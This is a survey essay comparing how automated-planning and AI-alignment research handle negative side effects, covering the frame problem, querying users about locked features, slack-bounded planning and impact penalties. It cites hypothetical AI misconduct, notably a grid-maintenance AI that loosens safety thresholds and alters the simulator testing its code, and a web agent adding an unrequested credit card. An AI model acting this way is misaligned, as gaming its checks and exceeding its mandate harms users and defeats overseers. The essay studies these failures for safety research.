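# Side effects in automated planning and in AI alignment: how two research communities compare and what they took from each other

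## The side-effects problem and the two research communities

In artificial intelligence, a side effect is a change that an agent causes while pursuing its objective but that is not part of that objective. An agent here is any program or robot that chooses actions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the example that much later work repeats. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase.

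The robot may have learned its task perfectly. Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, attributed the problem to its objective. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", and an agent that optimizes it may accept major disruption elsewhere for even a tiny gain on the task. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such mishap beforehand. Amodei and colleagues suggested several remedies, including penalties on the agent's impact. They also expected side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of a room may reflect what people want from it, which makes a disturbance more likely to spoil something than to improve it.

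Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a designer might leave out the vase because people easily forget preferences that their surroundings already satisfy. In their version, Alice sends a household robot to a purple door. Every vase in the room is intact when she gives the order, so nothing prompts her to mention them.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) uses the term "side effects" only for effects that would still occur if an oracle gave the agent the best possible behavior for its specified reward, so better learning would not prevent them. This excludes the damage an agent does by trying things out during training, which researchers study separately as safe exploration.

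Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, cite a real case in which a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. For agents built on language models, *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) gives the hypothetical case of a web agent that books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better deal.

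### Competing definitions

The broadest definition comes from work on planning. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change to the state, whether good, bad or trivial, that results from a plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) refers instead to changes in the real world, because an inaccurate model can fail to predict what a plan will do.

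A side effect is negative when someone it affects does not want it. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar define negative side effects in roughly this way, as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. Two years later, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) added a condition in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, where they refer to "undesired, unmodeled effects". Their example is a robot that pushes a box across a room as fast as it can. Its model includes everything it needs to minimize the time, but not what the box does to a rug on the way. They posit a function N(ζ, E), which the agent may not know, that gives the probability of a negative side effect when the agent follows the trajectory ζ (a sequence of states and actions) in the environment E.

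The definitions mostly agree about the vase but differ on other cases. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) treats the eggs a robot breaks to make an omelette as an intended effect, because an omelette cannot be made without breaking them. Under Klassen and colleagues' wording, the broken eggs are a side effect if the goal specifies only the finished omelette. Another case involves self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls that would not leave the road. The cars' objective, not to run into obstacles, was acceptable, but they lacked the knowledge that a car can edge forward and startle the birds. Saisubramanian and colleagues count the resulting standstill as a negative side effect, but a definition based only on careless objectives would exclude it.

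### Describing the agent's world

Most research on side effects describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, which are the ways the world can be, and a set of actions. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

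A policy is a rule that tells the agent which action to take in each state. Its value is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows the rule from the starting state, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest value. Policies are judged only by their rewards, so an omission in the reward function matters a great deal.

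In a factored MDP, each state is a list of the values of separate features, such as the robot's location, whether a door is open, and whether a carpet is clean. This lets researchers describe side effects by naming the features that changed, and model actions that affect one feature while leaving the others alone. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) use such a model in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. In their model, the action "toggle" changes the state of a switch and has no effect on boxes, doors or carpets.

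STRIPS planning has no probabilities and, in its basic form, no rewards. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and every fact outside the set counts as false. Facts that actions can change are called fluents. Each action a has preconditions that must hold before the agent can take it, a set of fluents it adds, Add(a), and a set it deletes, Del(a). Taking the action in state s removes the deleted fluents and then puts in the added ones, so the next state is (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a). The goal is a set of fluents that must be true at the end, and a plan is a sequence of actions that achieves it.

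Fluents make the broad definition of a side effect exact. Klassen and colleagues compare the states before and after the plan. Any fluent that becomes true without appearing in the goal is a side effect, and so is any fluent that was true at the start and no longer is. This definition includes harmless changes, such as the robot's new position, and misses any change the vocabulary cannot express. Klassen and colleagues suspect that classical planning overlooked side effects because people wrote planning models by hand for particular tasks, often without the symbols needed to represent side effects.

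### The frame problem

Several of these papers connect side effects with the much older frame problem. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to prove, in formal logic, that a person who looks up a telephone number can then call it. The proof stalled because nothing in their premises established that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They could add that premise, but then they would need a similar one for every action and every fluent it does not change, up to m × n statements for m fluents and n actions. McCarthy's draft abstract *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) defines the frame problem as how to describe the effects of actions without having to state all the fluents that do not change.

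*Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) uses ten light bulbs to illustrate the burden of describing an action state by state. Each bulb is on or off, so the room has 2^10 = 1,024 possible states, and a description of flipping one switch has to cover all of them. Ideally, the description would say only that the switch changes its own bulb and leave it implicit that nothing else changes. STRIPS allows this through the frame assumption, a convention that any fluent an action neither adds nor deletes keeps its truth value.

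The resemblance to the vase example is only partial. A frame axiom states what an action leaves unchanged. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* gives two for a robot that drops something: objects keep their colour, and an unbroken object stays unbroken if it is not fragile or is not the object dropped. A robot with a complete and correct set of such axioms can predict exactly which vases will break. It may still break one, because a prediction does not specify whether the vase should survive.

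*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) makes the most careful comparison between the frame problem and the side-effects problem. The frame problem is how to specify the ways in which an action does not change the environment, and the side-effects problem is how to avoid unnecessary changes. Both require someone to consider a vast number of things unrelated to the task. Lindner and colleagues make the same point by splitting the reward into a part for the task and a part for the environment, where the second part has to cover everything that is "supposed to remain unchanged". The word "supposed" introduces a preference, whereas McCarthy and Hayes needed only facts about what an action leaves unchanged.

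The step matters because the STRIPS convention does not carry over from action descriptions to goals. Assuming that whatever an action's description omits stays the same works for prediction, but requiring that whatever the goal omits stay the same would forbid making the omelette and would often forbid the robot to move.

In planning research, Saisubramanian and colleagues also attribute incomplete models partly to the qualification and ramification problems, two relatives of the frame problem. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition on which an action's success depends. For example, flipping a switch lights the bulb only if, among many other conditions, no war has cut the power line to the house. The ramification problem concerns an action's indirect consequences, such as someone now being able to read in the lit room. Both problems involve missing facts, which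 fits a definition of negative side effects that requires them to be unmodeled.

### Two communities

Two bodies of research grew up around this problem, and venue, method and typical example usually suffice to tell them apart.

Planning papers appear at the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS), at the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS), and in the planning tracks of the two large general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. Planning researchers typically start from an explicit model of the task, accept that it is incomplete in some respect, and let a person fill the gap by answering questions or giving feedback. Their examples are domestic or industrial. In a domestic example, a housekeeping robot leaves a door open and the cat escapes. In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024),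 warehouse robots that do little or no harm separately cause harm when they work at the same time.

Alignment papers appear at machine-learning conferences and safety workshops, and as preprints. Some of the discussion takes place on web forums. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, for instance, appeared as a forum post inviting corrections. Researchers usually add a general penalty to the reward of a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error, and test the agent in small grid-shaped worlds. The examples are also everyday ones, such as vases and eggs, but the motive is often concern about larger risks. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) ends with the concern that a human-level AI would have "a huge range of (unintended) negative side effects on humanity".

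These labels are for papers and fit people badly, as the work of Zhang, Durfee and Singh shows. IJCAI lists their *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* under "Planning and Scheduling", and an AAMAS version, *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), also has planning keywords. Yet Singh (2017) had already presented the research at a workshop called "Aligned Artificial Intelligence", and Amodei and colleagues inspired the three researchers' test problem.

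A paper's venue and method can also suggest different communities. The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind is clearly alignment research, but it appeared at a safety workshop held alongside IJCAI. Klassen and colleagues published at AAAI and used STRIPS, but their agents don't ask people questions, and they credit the non-interactive penalty methods as their inspiration. Shah and colleagues are on the alignment side, but their paper resembles the planning work in that it infers what people want instead of penalizing all change.

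### A robot, a switch and a carpet

A simplified version of Zhang and colleagues' test problem can be solved by hand under either approach. A robot must reach a switch and turn it off. The short route takes 2 units of time or energy and crosses a clean carpet, which the robot's wheels would permanently dirty. The long route takes 6 units and changes nothing else in the house. The user has asked the robot to turn off the switch but has not said whether the carpet matters.

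As a factored MDP, the problem has three features: the robot's position, the switch and the carpet. The reward is the negative of the cost, so without discounting the short route has a value of −2 and the long route −6. A robot that maximizes this reward crosses the carpet. In STRIPS terms, the crossing deletes the fluent "carpet clean" and no action adds it back. The goal does not include that fluent, so its loss is a side effect, though whether it is a negative one depends on the user.

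The model contains all the relevant facts, including the dirt, the exact cost of each route and everything each route leaves unchanged, so the frame problem causes no difficulty here. Let D be the harm to the user from a dirty carpet, in the same units as the route costs. The short route then has a total cost of 2 + D, compared with 6 for the detour, so the detour is worth taking whenever D is greater than 4. The robot's instructions don't specify D. It is zero if the user plans to throw the carpet out tomorrow, in which case the detour wastes 4, but it may be in the hundreds if the carpet is an heirloom.

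## The planning approach: learn from people what to avoid, then plan within limits

The robot in the carpet example can work out everything except D, the harm that a dirty carpet would do to its user. The user knows a good deal about D but nothing about planning. So planning researchers leave the robot's model of its task unchanged, have the robot learn from people which side effects to avoid, and limit what it may do while it learns or how much effort it may spend on avoiding them.

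### The case for correcting a system already in use

Saisubramanian and colleagues write in their overview of the field that developers generally test an AI system for catastrophic failures before releasing it, so the problems that emerge later tend to be milder and harder to foresee. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and locked onto it. This problem emerged only after the machines reached Asia, and the overview lists cultural differences between developers and users as one cause of such problems. A more careful designer might have caught this one, but other households will have other habits that designers may not foresee.

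Suppose a self-driving car drives through puddles at full speed and soaks people on the sidewalk. Its developers could rewrite the reward function, but the new function might make the car drive worse or introduce new hazards, so they would have to evaluate the whole system again, probably with the cars off the road. Saisubramanian and colleagues think this is justified when a side effect threatens safety, but hardly for a splash. In that case, they would leave the tested driving model intact and add a separate penalty for the side effect, which lets the car improve while in service.

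The argument works best for moderate harms, which matter but do not warrant a recall. Saisubramanian and colleagues conjecture that many side effects are of this kind. They give no count, but they set up a public repository where researchers can report cases.

Some planners use models that deliberately leave out possible outcomes, which makes planning faster. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019) studied the side effects of this in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*. Their example is a robot on a sidewalk that slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. If its model omits sliding and it slides anyway, it has no action ready and must stop in the street to replan. They proposed that the user specify where replanning is unsafe. In their experiments, the planner then used the full model wherever it estimated at least a 0.25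 chance of reaching such a place, and a simplified model elsewhere.

### Free, locked and unknown features

The robot that Zhang and colleagues described in 2018 knows the effects and cost of every action, but not which changes its user would mind. It sorts the features of its factored MDP into free, locked and unknown. It may change free features, such as its own location, but must never change locked ones, such as the state of a priceless vase. To the user, every feature is either free or locked. The robot may not know which, but it never mistakes one for the other.

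Until it learns otherwise, the robot treats every unknown feature as locked. Zhang and colleagues call the best policy under this rule safely optimal. They find it with a linear program, a standard way to maximize a weighted sum under linear constraints. The variables are x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the robot takes action a in state s. The program maximizes the total reward,

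Σ x(s, a) r(s, a),

while keeping the counts consistent with how the world works. For every state s′,

Σ x(s′, a′) = γ Σ x(s, a) T(s′ | s, a) + (1 if s′ is the starting state, otherwise 0),

where the sum on the left runs over actions and the one on the right over all states and actions. Apart from the discount factor γ, this means that the robot leaves each state as often as it enters it or starts there. The safety rule is a further constraint: x(s, a) = 0 for every action in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. The robot may not even open an unknown door and close it again afterwards.

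In the carpet example, the carpet is an unknown feature. The safety constraint rules out every state with a dirty carpet, including those on the short route, so the robot takes the long route at a cost of 6. If the user would not have minded a dirty carpet, the robot has added 4 to the cost unnecessarily by not asking.

### Choosing what to ask

A robot that asked about every unknown feature would soon exhaust its user's patience, so Zhang and colleagues first have it drop the features that no good plan would change. Their full test house has three doors, three boxes and a carpet. With nothing locked, the fastest route to the switch crosses the carpet. With the carpet locked, the best route moves box 1 and opens door 2. If box 1 is locked too, the robot moves box 2 instead, and if it may move neither box, it walks around all the boxes and still opens door 2. These four routes are the dominating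 policies, meaning each is the best available under some set of answers the user might give. Together they change only the carpet, boxes 1 and 2, and door 2, so the robot has no reason to ask about box 3 or the exterior door.

Each of four relevant features can be locked or free, which gives 16 combinations. DomPolicies, the algorithm that finds the dominating policies, skips 11 of them, because a route that is best under one list of locked features is still best under a longer list, provided it changes none of the features on the longer list. In the worst case, the work still doubles with each additional relevant feature.

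The robot may interrupt the user only once, to ask about k features. It chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most it could lose by asking that question instead of another. Suppose the carpet example has a third route, which has a cost of 3 and moves a box, and the robot may ask about one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the box is free. The robot then takes the long route, at a cost of 6, when it could have taken the box route at a cost of 3, so its regret is 3. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the box is locked and the carpet is free. It then takes the long route when it could have taken the carpet route at a cost of 2, so its regret is 4. It should therefore ask about the carpet.

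In general, let Φ(π′) be the set of unknown features that a dominating policy π′ changes, and let V*(F) be the value of the best safe policy once the robot knows that the features in F are free. The maximum regret of a question about the set of features Q is

MR(Q) = max [V(π′) − V*(Q ∩ Φ(π′))],

taken over the dominating policies that change at most k unknown features. The formula amounts to imagining an adversary who picks the route that the robot will most regret missing and declares free only the features on that route.

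Computing MR for every possible question would take too long, so Zhang and colleagues proved two shortcuts. Their algorithm, MMRQ-k, builds a limited set of features that must contain a best question. It also skips a new question if an earlier one covered every feature that the new question covers on the earlier question's worst-case route.

The researchers tested MMRQ-k on a 6 by 6 grid with 10 carpets in random places, a robot in one corner and a switch in the opposite one. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty, while crossing a bare cell carried a random penalty between 0 and 1, which favored routes over the carpets. Two edges of the grid never had carpets, which guaranteed one safe path. Over 1,500 trials, the researchers compared MMRQ-k with a brute-force search, random questions and a greedy heuristic called the chain of adversaries. They scored questions from 0, for the smallest possible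 maximum regret, to 1, for a question that could not help.

MMRQ-k matched the brute-force search in every case and was much faster as k grew. Zhang and colleagues report brute-force running times only up to k = 3. The greedy heuristic often found the best question when k was small but did worse for larger k. When the robot could ask about nearly all the carpets, even random questions were good. MMRQ-k had its largest advantage when the robot could ask about 4 of 10 relevant features.

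Minimax regret ignores how likely the user is to say yes, which could be a weakness. Zhang and colleagues checked this by giving each feature a probability p of being free and measuring expected regret. MMRQ-k still did better than the greedy heuristic unless p was close to 0 or 1. They also tested features that the robot may change if it restores them in time, such as a door it closes behind it. The greedy heuristic selected two questions about the same door, while MMRQ-k selected questions about the door and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one extra step.

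These experiments used simulated users instead of people, and their answers were always correct. On larger problems, the robot would need approximations to choose its questions. A poor choice could make it miss a better route but would not endanger the locked features, because the safety rule applies to the plan the robot carries out.

### When the robot knows no safe plan

MMRQ-k cannot start unless the robot already knows a safe route, because it measures every question by how much the answer could improve on that route. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) removed that requirement in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either has a safe plan or has proved that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the user that it cannot reach the goal safely. They also require a safe policy to reach the goal, because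 otherwise a robot that stood still and changed nothing would count as safe.

The aim is to ask as few questions as possible on average, given the probability that each feature is free. In one example, a robot has two routes to a switch. The upper route changes features 1 and 2, and the lower route changes features 1 and 3. Feature 1 is free with probability 0.5, and features 2 and 3 are each free with probability 0.6. Asking about feature 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average, because if it is locked, both routes are closed and the robot can stop after one question. An obvious alternative is to try to confirm the most likely route, starting with the feature most likely to be free, which is 2 or 3. That takes 2.24 questions on average.

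To prove that no safe plan exists, the robot needs to find at least one locked feature on every dominating policy's route. To prove that one does exist, it can look for a free feature in every irreducible infeasible set, which is Zhang and colleagues' term for a set of features that leaves no route if all of them are locked, but opens a route if any one is freed. In the example, these sets are {1} and {2, 3}, so the robot has a safe plan once it knows that feature 1 and either feature 2 or feature 3 are free. Both tasks are set-cover problems, in which one tries to pick few items so that every set contains at least one of them. The robot can choose which feature to ask about, but the user's answer determines which of the two problems that feature helps to solve.

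The researchers' set-cover heuristic asks about the feature expected to make the most progress on the two problems combined. The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic instead estimates how many questions would remain after each possible answer. On 6 by 6 grids with 5 walls and 10 to 14 carpets, with 200 trials per data point, both heuristics came close to the smallest possible average number of questions. Finding the optimal question took about 41 seconds with 14 carpets. The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic did slightly better than the set-cover heuristic but needed slightly more computation. It also did best on a 10 by 10 grid with 40 carpets, where finding the optimum required too much computation. Simpler rules were competitive when most features were likely to be free or most were likely to be locked.

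### The task first, within a slack

Saisubramanian and colleagues object that a robot that stops when it finds no safe plan is little use when some side effects are unavoidable. For example, if every road to the destination has puddles, the passenger still expects to arrive, preferably with minimal splashing.

Their own method, the subject of Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, gives the agent two objectives in strict order, written o₁ ≻ o₂. The task, o₁, comes first, and minimizing negative side effects, o₂, comes second. The agent begins with no knowledge of its side effects and has to learn a function R_N(s, a), the penalty for taking action a in state s. The slack δ ≥ 0 is the largest loss on the task that it may accept to reduce that penalty. Let V₁*(s₀) be the best value the agent can achieve on the task from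 the starting state, and V₁^π(s₀) the value that a policy π achieves. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected penalty among those that satisfy

V₁*(s₀) − V₁^π(s₀) ≤ δ.

With no slack, the planner can choose only among policies that are optimal for the task, and all of these may have side effects. The slack is in the same units as the task objective, so a user who knows how much delay is tolerable can set it directly. The more common approach, a weighted sum of the two objectives, requires someone to decide how many minutes of the robot's time equal one rug cleaning.

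The journal version by Saisubramanian and colleagues includes an algorithm for calculating how much slack the agent needs to avoid side effects altogether. The agent solves the task once with all its actions and once without the actions that cause side effects, and takes the difference in value. In the carpet example the values are −2 and −6, so a robot that has learned that dirtying the carpet is bad takes the long route only if the slack is at least 4. If the task is impossible without the harmful actions, the algorithm returns an infinite slack and the user has to choose a finite one. The user may also override a calculated slack that seems too high.

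This robot crosses the carpet before learning anything about it, whatever the slack. Zhang and colleagues' robot makes the opposite mistake and avoids a carpet that might not matter. That mistake loses the user at most 4, the length of the unnecessary detour, whereas crossing the carpet loses the user D minus the 4 that the robot saved. Crossing turns out well for the user if D is small and very badly if the carpet is an heirloom.

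A slack also limits how much the agent may give up to avoid harm without comparing that amount with the harm. With a slack of 4, the robot makes the detour even if D is only 1, so it gives up 4 to avoid a harm of 1. With a slack of 3, it dirties the heirloom. Saisubramanian and colleagues recognize that an agent may give up too much. In their example, an agent that may give up half the value of its task does so even if giving up a quarter would have left a penalty of only three units. They suggest showing users the results of several slacks and letting them choose.

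Their planning model, a lexicographic MDP, applies the limit separately in each state. When the agent turns to side effects, it may consider only actions whose task value is within η = (1 − γ)δ of the best action's. Even if it lost η at every step forever, the discounted total would be η/(1 − γ) = δ, so the overall loss stays within the slack. The per-state limit can be much stricter than a limit on the total loss. With γ = 0.95, the value in their experiments, a slack of 4 permits a loss of only 0.2 at any single choice. A robot that loses all 4 at one fork in its route breaks the per-state limit even though its total loss is within the slack. The carpet calculation above uses the limit on the total loss.

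### Learning the penalty from feedback

The agent learns R_N by collecting feedback on some of its actions and training a random forest to predict the penalty for the others. A random forest averages many decision trees. The agent then plans again with the predicted penalties. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several sources of feedback, each with its own weaknesses.

| Feedback | How it works | Weakness |
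|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The agent picks states and actions at random, and a person gives the exact penalty for each | People can rarely give an exact number |
| Strict approval | A person rejects every randomly chosen action that has a negative side effect | The agent cannot tell mild effects from severe ones |
| Lenient approval | A person rejects only the actions with severe effects | The agent never learns about mild effects |
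| Corrections | A person watches the agent work and replaces unacceptable actions with acceptable ones | The person must watch constantly, and the agent assumes that every other action in that state is bad |
| Demonstrations | A person performs the whole task, and the agent compares this with its own plan | The agent assumes that every difference marks a side effect, and learns nothing about states the person did not visit |
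| Exploration | The agent tries random actions, usually in a simulator, and receives penalties | The agent stays mostly near its usual route, and a designer must specify the penalties |

The agent learns the size of the penalty only from random queries and exploration. With other feedback, it records zero for an acceptable action and a fixed penalty for an unacceptable one. Demonstrations and corrections can therefore make harmless actions look harmful. If a person walks around the left side of a table and the robot had planned to go around the right, the robot treats the right side as unacceptable, even though either side would have been fine.

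Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the feedback types in two simulated domains, each with five maps of 15 by 15 cells. In one, an agent pushes a box to a goal as quickly as possible, and the box dirties some floor surfaces. In the other, a car drives to a destination past puddles. Each move costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed, and driving fast through a puddle splashes water. A severe side effect, such as splashing a pedestrian, has a penalty of 10, and a mild one has a penalty of 5. The results are averages over 100 trials.

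When the agent could avoid side effects, learning from corrections took the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the penalty after 500 queries, while lenient approval did less well because it left out mild side effects. Adding more demonstrations did not always improve results, but demonstrations were better than no feedback. Exploration covered the smallest part of the state space but still worked well, because the states near the agent's usual route are often the ones that matter for its task.

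On maps where every route caused some side effect, the researchers set the slack at 15 percent of the expected cost of the task. The slacks they had calculated for the other maps were typically 15 percent or less. Strict approval did worse on these maps, because an agent that cannot avoid all harm needs to know which harms are mild. Learning from demonstrations caught up with the other methods.

A separate test on the maps with avoidable side effects varied the slack from 40 to 100 percent of the calculated value. Penalties tended to fall as the slack rose, and the cost of the task hardly changed. This is encouraging, but avoidance adds little cost in the driving domain, where slowing down adds only 1 to the cost of a move. The test also used 7,000 queries for the human feedback types, far more than a household would answer.

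Saisubramanian and colleagues also tested a method from alignment research, adapted from Krakovna and colleagues, that penalizes departures from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. It performed poorly with a model of side effects learned from random queries, but much better with a perfect model, sometimes rivaling an agent with full knowledge. Saisubramanian's team had to modify the method because its assumptions do not hold in their setting, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original.

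This approach works only if the agent can perceive what makes an action harmful. In *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) explicitly assume that side effects correlate with features already in the agent's model. When the researchers later removed the floor surface from the box-pushing model, the agent learned less from every kind of feedback because it could not distinguish rug from bare floor. For such cases, they propose that a person change the environment instead, for example by moving the rug.

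### Later versions

To make better use of people's time, the more recent *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets the agent choose both in which states to ask for feedback and what kind to request. The agent groups similar states and asks more often in groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. It chooses a type of feedback based on how much it has learned from that type before, how much effort the type demands and how likely the person is to respond.

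In four simulated domains, this approach caused about as much harm as the alternatives or less. Three of the domains used simulated answers, and the fourth, the Atari game Freeway, used recordings of people's play and eye movements. Corrections were again the most effective single type of feedback, but they required constant supervision. Approval was much more useful when combined with corrections. The best order for giving feedback varied by domain. Demonstrations worked better before corrections when the agent was pushing a box, but after them when it was trying not to break vases.

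Anand and Saisubramanian replaced the slack with a weighted sum of task reward and learned penalty, giving both a weight of 1, which removed the limit on how far task performance could fall. In the vase domain, where some breakage was unavoidable, the average task cost was 36 for an agent that ignored side effects, 63 for their agent, and about 54 for an agent with full knowledge of the penalties.

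*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) still uses the slack, with human feedback, for agents that have to coordinate to avoid harm.

The strict ordering is a more basic limitation. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that always puts its task first is unsuited to situations where the harm is safety-critical. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) allows the order to change with the situation. For example, a car could put travel time first on a highway, pedestrian safety first in a busy urban area, and avoiding uneven surfaces first in a construction zone.

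The planner computes a separate policy for each of these contexts and then combines them, which can create loops. For example, a highway policy might send the car into the city while the city policy sends it back. Rustagi and colleagues check whether the car can reach its goal from every state. If it cannot, they recompute the policies for the lower-priority contexts while keeping the higher-priority ones fixed, and include more contexts until the loop disappears. They assume that some loop-free combination exists. The designer supplies the contexts and the order of objectives in each. If nobody has specified which context applies where, the agent infers this from a few expert demonstrations.

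## The alignment approach: penalize impact

The planning methods work only if a person can point out a harmful side effect before the agent acts or soon afterwards. Alignment researchers worry about agents for which people would identify too few of the side effects, or identify them too late. Their usual response is impact regularization, which subtracts from the agent's reward a penalty for how much the agent changes the world or what it can still do there.

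### The case for a general penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe goals that seem harmless but become dangerous when a very powerful AI pursues them. A weak AI with the goal of filtering spam will sort messages, but a very powerful one could shut down the internet. It could also rid a patient of cancer by killing the patient and destroying every cell. A designer can add clauses against killing people, imprisoning them or making them unhappy, but the list has to grow with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to keep the crude goal and require the AI to leave the world much as it would otherwise have been. Such an AI would filter a few more messages and do nothing drastic.

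Even if designers notice a mistake in a reward function, it may be too late. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) describe reward design as a game with several rounds, in which designers write a reward function, watch what the agent does and correct the function. A correction is enough if a factory robot has gone to the wrong place, but it helps little if the robot has already wrecked the equipment it needs. They therefore want the agent to preserve its ability to pursue the correct objective before anyone knows what that objective is.

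*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the argument about lists a mathematical form. The paper compares two agents. The first knows its environment and maximizes a proxy for the designer's true reward. The second acts without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes, so it achieves little but also does little harm. For the first agent to do no worse than a safety threshold near the second agent's performance, the proxy must contain a minimum number of bits of information about the true reward. The designer must supply alternative outcomes because any given one will probably turn out to be unattainable, and the minimum grows with the number of alternatives and with the information needed to identify one safe outcome.

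In one example from Marklund and colleagues, an AI maintains the software of an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and then alters the simulator that tests its code. An incompetent agent would pose little danger to the grid. Designers could rule out these changes once they had seen them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to rule them all out in advance.

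The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement can still be enormous. They also assume that the proxy reward carries no information about the particular environment. A penalty that compares the world with what would have happened without the agent does carry that information, so the theorem supports the worry about lists but doesn't settle whether impact penalties are the answer. Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting the agent's capabilities, for instance by keeping its behavior close to that of a base policy.

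Proponents of impact penalties hope that "change little" is easier to define than "do what people value". Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep filling a cauldron that is already full. A low-impact agent would fill the cauldron and stop. The Alignment Forum's version of the entry, *low impact*, suggests that low impact may have a much simpler core than avoiding bad impacts. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna called the research "minimalistic value alignment", because an agent that misunderstands what people want could still avoid catastrophe.

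In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues also argued against relying on human feedback alone, because what an agent learns from feedback depends on the range of situations in which it received feedback and on how well it generalizes to new ones. They expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable, though they did not test this. They suggested that combining the penalty with feedback would leave people with less to teach the agent.

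### From a list of ideas to a formula

When Amodei and colleagues described the problem in 2016, they listed several possible remedies. One was to define a penalty for changing the environment, or to give the agent a limited budget of change. Another was to learn the penalty over many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. They also considered making the agent uncertain about its reward, with the assumption that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. Other methods would model the interests of everyone the agent affects.

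Another idea was to penalize the agent's influence, so that a cleaning robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plan to use the water there. The best-known measure of influence, empowerment, is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can convey about the future state. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its environment rather than how important the effects are. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. An agent penalized for empowerment might also destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

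Armstrong and Levinstein worked out the idea of penalizing change in more detail. Their AI maximizes

U = u − μR,

where u is the utility of its task, R is its impact and μ is a weight. They put an upper limit on u so that the AI could not justify a huge impact by a huge gain on the task. To define R, they compare the world with one in which the AI never came on. They imagine that the starting signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal arrives.

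Taken literally, every action has an impact, because it moves particles that would otherwise have been elsewhere. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe a world w by a list V_w of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their definitions of impact is the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any such list:

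R = max |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not X)|.

They think the list for a superintelligent AI would need millions or billions of entries, so that the AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. The AI would estimate the probabilities itself, so nobody would have to measure these quantities.

An AI with so little impact might be useless. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, a low-impact AI would not aim the laser that could deflect it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using two AIs, one to calculate each coordinate of the target. Each AI's objective would count only worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so giving a correct coordinate has little impact. But with both AIs on, the two coordinates together let the laser deflect the asteroid. This fails if the AIs can observe each other. These were thought experiments, and later researchers tested impact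 penalties on learning agents.

### Three baselines

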